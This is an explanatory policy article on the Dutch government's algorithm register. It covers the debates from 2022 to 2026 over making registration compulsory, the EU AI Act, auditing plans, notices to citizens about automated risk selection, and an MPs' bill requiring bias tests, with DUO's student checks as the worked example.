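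The model addresses a weakness of the register. An entry can earn an algorithm the first two stars, but a clear description may not reveal that the algorithm discriminates. Someone usually has to check or test it to find out. Valize of the PVV liked the idea and compared it to a quality mark that the register could display. Buijsse of the VVD did not want a model for algorithms alone and preferred common design principles for all digital government services.

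Szabó called the model ambitious and interesting. He said that the government did not use it, but that existing policy matched parts of it, especially the first two levels. He promised to study the model and discuss it in his letter about the scientific standard, and he confirmed this promise for the record at the end of the debate. The letter of 9 May does not mention the model.

Open State's paper also explains the disputed 2%, which compares the 286 impactful algorithms in the register with an estimated 16,000 impactful algorithms and high-risk AI systems across the government. The IAMA's developers had supplied the basis for that estimate, an average of ten for each of about 1,600 public bodies. The 16,000 therefore never covered every government algorithm, which makes it a more relevant comparison for the register than the MPs' wording implied. The estimate is still very rough, since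 the developers' average would give ten such algorithms to the climate ministry, which had found none.

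## Whether registration should be compulsory

No Dutch law requires government bodies to put their algorithms in the register. The lower house asked for a legal requirement when it adopted Laurens Dassen's motion, about a year before the register went online. Van Huffelen, Szabó and Van Marum each had to respond to that request, and none introduced the requirement.

### Waiting for the AI Act

In December 2022 Van Huffelen told parliament that she would prepare the registration duty and that it would probably take effect in 2024 at the earliest. According to her letter for the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, the cabinet first needed to define which algorithms the duty would cover, and then to test whether government bodies could carry it out.

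She made these choices depend on the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal. The draft already required a public EU database of high-risk AI systems, so a separate Dutch definition might have clashed with the European one. Waiting was reasonable at that point, but it weakened her promise, because she wrote that once the Act was final she would consider whether extra requirements for government algorithms were desirable at all.

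In April 2024 Valize of the PVV told her that events in Europe were no reason to ignore a request from parliament, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate. The EU adopted the Act on 13 June, which removed the main reason for waiting. Szabó took office on behalf of the PVV less than three weeks later.

The Act also covered very few of the algorithms the register was meant for. By August 2025 the ministries had identified 13 high-risk AI systems and 247 impactful algorithms, according to Six Dijkstra and Kathmann. The Act's heavier duties therefore applied to only 5% of the combined total. One reason is that the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. DUO's discriminatory checks on students used such software, with level of education, age and distance from the parents' home as the criteria.

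### Szabó's comparison with digital accessibility

In the January 2025 debate, Szabó compared the register with digital accessibility, which means making websites and apps usable for people with disabilities. He had debated the subject as an MP some twenty years earlier. He said politicians had spent years naming and shaming ministries and local authorities before a law followed in 2018. He was annoyed that accessibility was still poor.

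Szabó came back to the comparison when Vermeer of the BBB asked when the government would stop using unregistered algorithms. He did not give a date, but said he would weigh legislation against other methods around the summer, once he knew whether the ministry's letters had worked. He warned that people did not always obey a law, so it would have to be combined with letters and direct pressure. He also promised to raise the register again in the council of ministers.

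The accessibility law suggests that legislation is not enough, but not that voluntary agreements work better. The government had tried persuasion for fourteen years before the law, and that had failed too. Szabó gave no figures from before and after 2018, so the law may have helped even though the results disappointed him.

Anyone can test a public website, but outsiders cannot see an algorithm that a government body has left out of the register. A registration law would therefore be hard to enforce unless a regulator could inspect each body's records. Szabó accepted the general point, telling MPs that there was no compliance without supervision.

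The best argument for a law is that it could bind municipalities, provinces and water boards, which Szabó could only try to persuade.

### What MPs proposed

Koekkoek of Volt wanted a legal duty to register. She described the previous four years as bungling and said people affected by a government algorithm should be able to look up information about it. Szabó agreed that the register had a large role in this. He again said he would return to the question of a legal duty around the summer.

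Vermeer's cut-off date would have given government bodies a stronger incentive to register, since they would have had to stop using any unregistered algorithm. But a strict ban in 2025 could have disrupted the tax authority, which was still far from registering all its impactful algorithms. Vermeer himself called automated processes almost indispensable for handling tax returns and state pension applications. A workable version would need a transition period and exceptions for algorithms that government bodies cannot safely publish. By the end of the evening, Vermeer still supported the idea but hoped it would not be necessary.

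Ergin of DENK cared more about how an algorithm worked than about whether it was registered. He wanted to ban government bodies outright from using an algorithm unless their safeguards were in order, and promised to propose this as an amendment to every relevant bill. This would address discrimination more directly than registration, because a registered algorithm can still discriminate. But somebody would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, which is much harder than checking whether an algorithm is registered.

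Six Dijkstra of NSC did not doubt Szabó's intentions, but complained that his answers kept coming down to "urging" and "making an effort". He asked how the policy could become less open-ended. Szabó replied, without answering the question, that the committee's themes and those of his planned digitalisation strategy should match, so that everyone spoke the same language.

Six Dijkstra was also wary of new legislation. He told Ergin that privacy law already required the government to tell people when an algorithm had helped make a decision about them, but that the government almost never did so. He questioned why it should add a law if officials ignored the existing one. He had made a similar point in April 2024, when he said that officials responsible for discriminatory algorithms had often disregarded warnings.

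This is a good argument against adding more general rules on fairness or privacy, but a weaker one against compulsory registration, because there is no existing registration law for officials to ignore. Six Dijkstra's position was more mixed than his question suggested, since he was already preparing a bill on testing algorithms.

### Van Marum's alternative

Szabó resigned before making the assessment he had promised for the summer. Van Marum gave the government's answer on 9 September 2025, in a letter from the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations. He did not consider a legal duty advisable "at this moment". He pointed to the growth of the register, greater awareness among government bodies and the AI Act, which had made it clearer which uses were risky.

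Instead, he wanted to make the algorithm framework auditable. An instruction to test regularly for bias, for example, gives an auditor little to check. An auditable version would have to specify what the organisation must do and what evidence it must keep. An independent IT auditor could then examine the organisation's systems and procedures and issue a statement on whether they met the requirements. The Centre for Information Security and Privacy Protection (CIP) was to work out the details with the auditing profession.

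The organisation's leaders would then have to answer to elected representatives, such as a municipal council, for the auditor's statement. Van Marum called this horizontal supervision and wanted national regulators to build on it. Szabó had already said in January that he wanted to encourage democratic control of algorithms in local government.

An audit could find problems that a register entry would not reveal, such as a bias test that nobody had carried out. But Van Marum did not say that audits would be compulsory or when the new framework would be ready. If audits are voluntary, an organisation that stays off the register can also decline an audit. Councillors would also need to understand the results well enough to ask critical questions, and Kathmann had warned in January that the government and parliament lacked knowledge of algorithms.

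Van Marum announced two studies by the government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk. One would examine whether the framework was practical and auditable, and the other whether register entries were accurate and complete. The second study would have been useful before he decided against a duty to register, because the register's growth alone could not show how many algorithms were missing. As of December 2026, no findings from either study are known, and it is unclear whether the audit service has completed them.

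### Telling people about risk selection

Kathmann and Six Dijkstra also tried to make the government's letters to citizens more open about algorithms. A parent or taxpayer is unlikely to search a register for an algorithm they have never heard of, but will probably read a letter about their own case. In the January debate, Kathmann wanted these letters to name the algorithm and the factors it had used, such as age or postcode. Vermeer objected that this could help tax evaders avoid checks. Kathmann accepted that the tax authority need not publish instructions for evading it, as long as it told people that it had selected them and how they could object.

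On 6 March 2025 the house adopted a motion by Kathmann and Six Dijkstra asking the government always to inform people when automated risk selection had led to a decision about them. The house wanted a response within three months. That deadline passed three days after Szabó resigned, and Van Marum did not reply until 14 November, in the Ministerie van BZK's *Kamerbrief motie-Kathmann/Six Dijkstra over burgers altijd informeren als er (deels) geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2025).

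He wrote that if risk selection leads to a check for fraud or other irregularities, and the check leads to a decision, the decision must mention the selection. Preferably it should also explain the selection's role and link to the algorithm's entry in the register or to the organisation's own website. This would make registration more useful, because people would receive the link when they needed it.

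Van Marum did not promise the detail that Kathmann had wanted. To explain why an algorithm picked a particular person, an organisation would have to pass information from the algorithm to other systems and translate it into plain language. He could not yet say whether this was feasible. He also declined the motion's request to design the new approach with the data protection authority, because an independent regulator could not help make the policy it supervised.

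Organisations told the ministry that even the basic notice would often require major legal and technical changes, and that some might not manage it fully. Van Marum therefore wanted them to start with checks for fraud and other irregularities, and turn later to algorithms that correct mistakes or offer help. He acknowledged that the same system sometimes served several of these purposes.

The reply supports Six Dijkstra's complaint about compliance. Van Marum said a decision must contain the notice, but then discussed a "realistic" timetable for introducing it. The approach can also miss people whom an algorithm repeatedly selects for checks that find nothing. They may never receive a decision that mentions the algorithm, so they could be victims of its bias without knowing it.

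Van Marum promised parliament an update before the summer recess of 2026. On 12 June 2026 parliament received the Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), which responds to the study of selection tools by the research firms Pro Facto and Hooghiemstra en Partners. Szabó had expected this response by the end of 2025. It is unconfirmed whether parliament also received the update on informing citizens.

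### Changing general administrative law

A more permanent solution would be to amend the General Administrative Law Act (Algemene wet bestuursrecht), which already requires government bodies to give sound reasons for their decisions. Its rules apply whether or not an official uses a computer, but do not specify what the official must disclose about an algorithm.

The government had held a public consultation on whether registration should be compulsory. Szabó told MPs in January 2025 that he would send them the analysis around the end of March or early in April. It arrived on 11 July, more than five weeks after he resigned. Van Marum signed the letter, but mistakenly attributed it to his predecessor in his reply of November 2025.

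The consultation drew sixteen responses, which Van Marum summarised for the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties. A group of academics, including the law professor A.C.M. Meuwese, proposed that whenever a public body used an algorithm to make a decision, the Act should also require it to explain in plain language which data it had used and which rules it had applied. This would help someone challenge a decision, for example if it relied on an outdated address or the wrong income.

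Explanations of individual decisions may not reveal discrimination, because each one can look reasonable while the algorithm treats a whole group unfairly. Researchers, journalists and interest groups need information about the algorithm as a whole to detect this. One private respondent therefore wanted the law to require registration of every algorithm used to prepare or make decisions. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had argued for the same duty in 2023.

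The association of Dutch municipalities, the VNG, wanted clear legal limits instead of general principles that public bodies and judges would have to interpret. It was not asking for compulsory registration, but its response shows that organisations subject to new rules do not always prefer voluntary guidance, since a precise law can be easier to follow than a vague one.

Van Marum thought the Act might need changing. He announced that the ministry would discuss possible amendments with public bodies, legal aid providers and the courts, and study what information citizens needed and which existing methods worked. He wanted to avoid rules that had no effect in practice. A separate bill to strengthen the Act was already in preparation, but he did not want to add the proposals on algorithms to it. In November 2025 the government was still investigating whether an amendment was necessary, and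 no later decision is known.

### The bill on testing algorithms

Six Dijkstra and Kathmann proposed their own bill, the Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen, without waiting for the government. It would make tests compulsory for algorithms that estimate the risk of someone breaking the rules or help to select people for checks. The duty would cover public bodies and partnerships in which they share data. They would have to publish the test results in the register, including which characteristics they had tested, and mention the results in their communication with citizens.

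DUO's student checks show why the MPs want statistical tests. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to students at the two lowest levels of vocational education. In 2014, 63.3% of these students had a non-European migration background, compared with 13.2% of university students. The algorithm could therefore disadvantage students with a migration background without using any data on their origins.

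DUO's process found misuse of the grant in 38.9% of the cases it checked in 2014, against 3.6% in a random sample. Random samples from 2014 and 2017 showed no statistical link between misuse and either education or age, so the better results must have come from something else, perhaps the distance criterion or other parts of the selection process. An organisation that tested only the process as a whole could have kept the education and age criteria, which did harm and had no demonstrated benefit.

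The MPs would also exclude machine learning from enforcement and supervision, because they consider such models too hard to explain. This would rule out a model like the one the benefits office trained on past applications. Simple rules are easier to explain and challenge, but they are not always fairer, as DUO's three criteria show. The testing requirement is therefore the stronger part of the proposal.

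The bill would make only part of the register compulsory. For example, a municipality that uses an algorithm to value houses for tax purposes could still choose whether to register the algorithm, because it does not look for people who might be breaking the rules. The MPs put the bill out for public consultation after Van Marum's decision of September 2025. It is unclear whether they have since submitted it to the House of Representatives.
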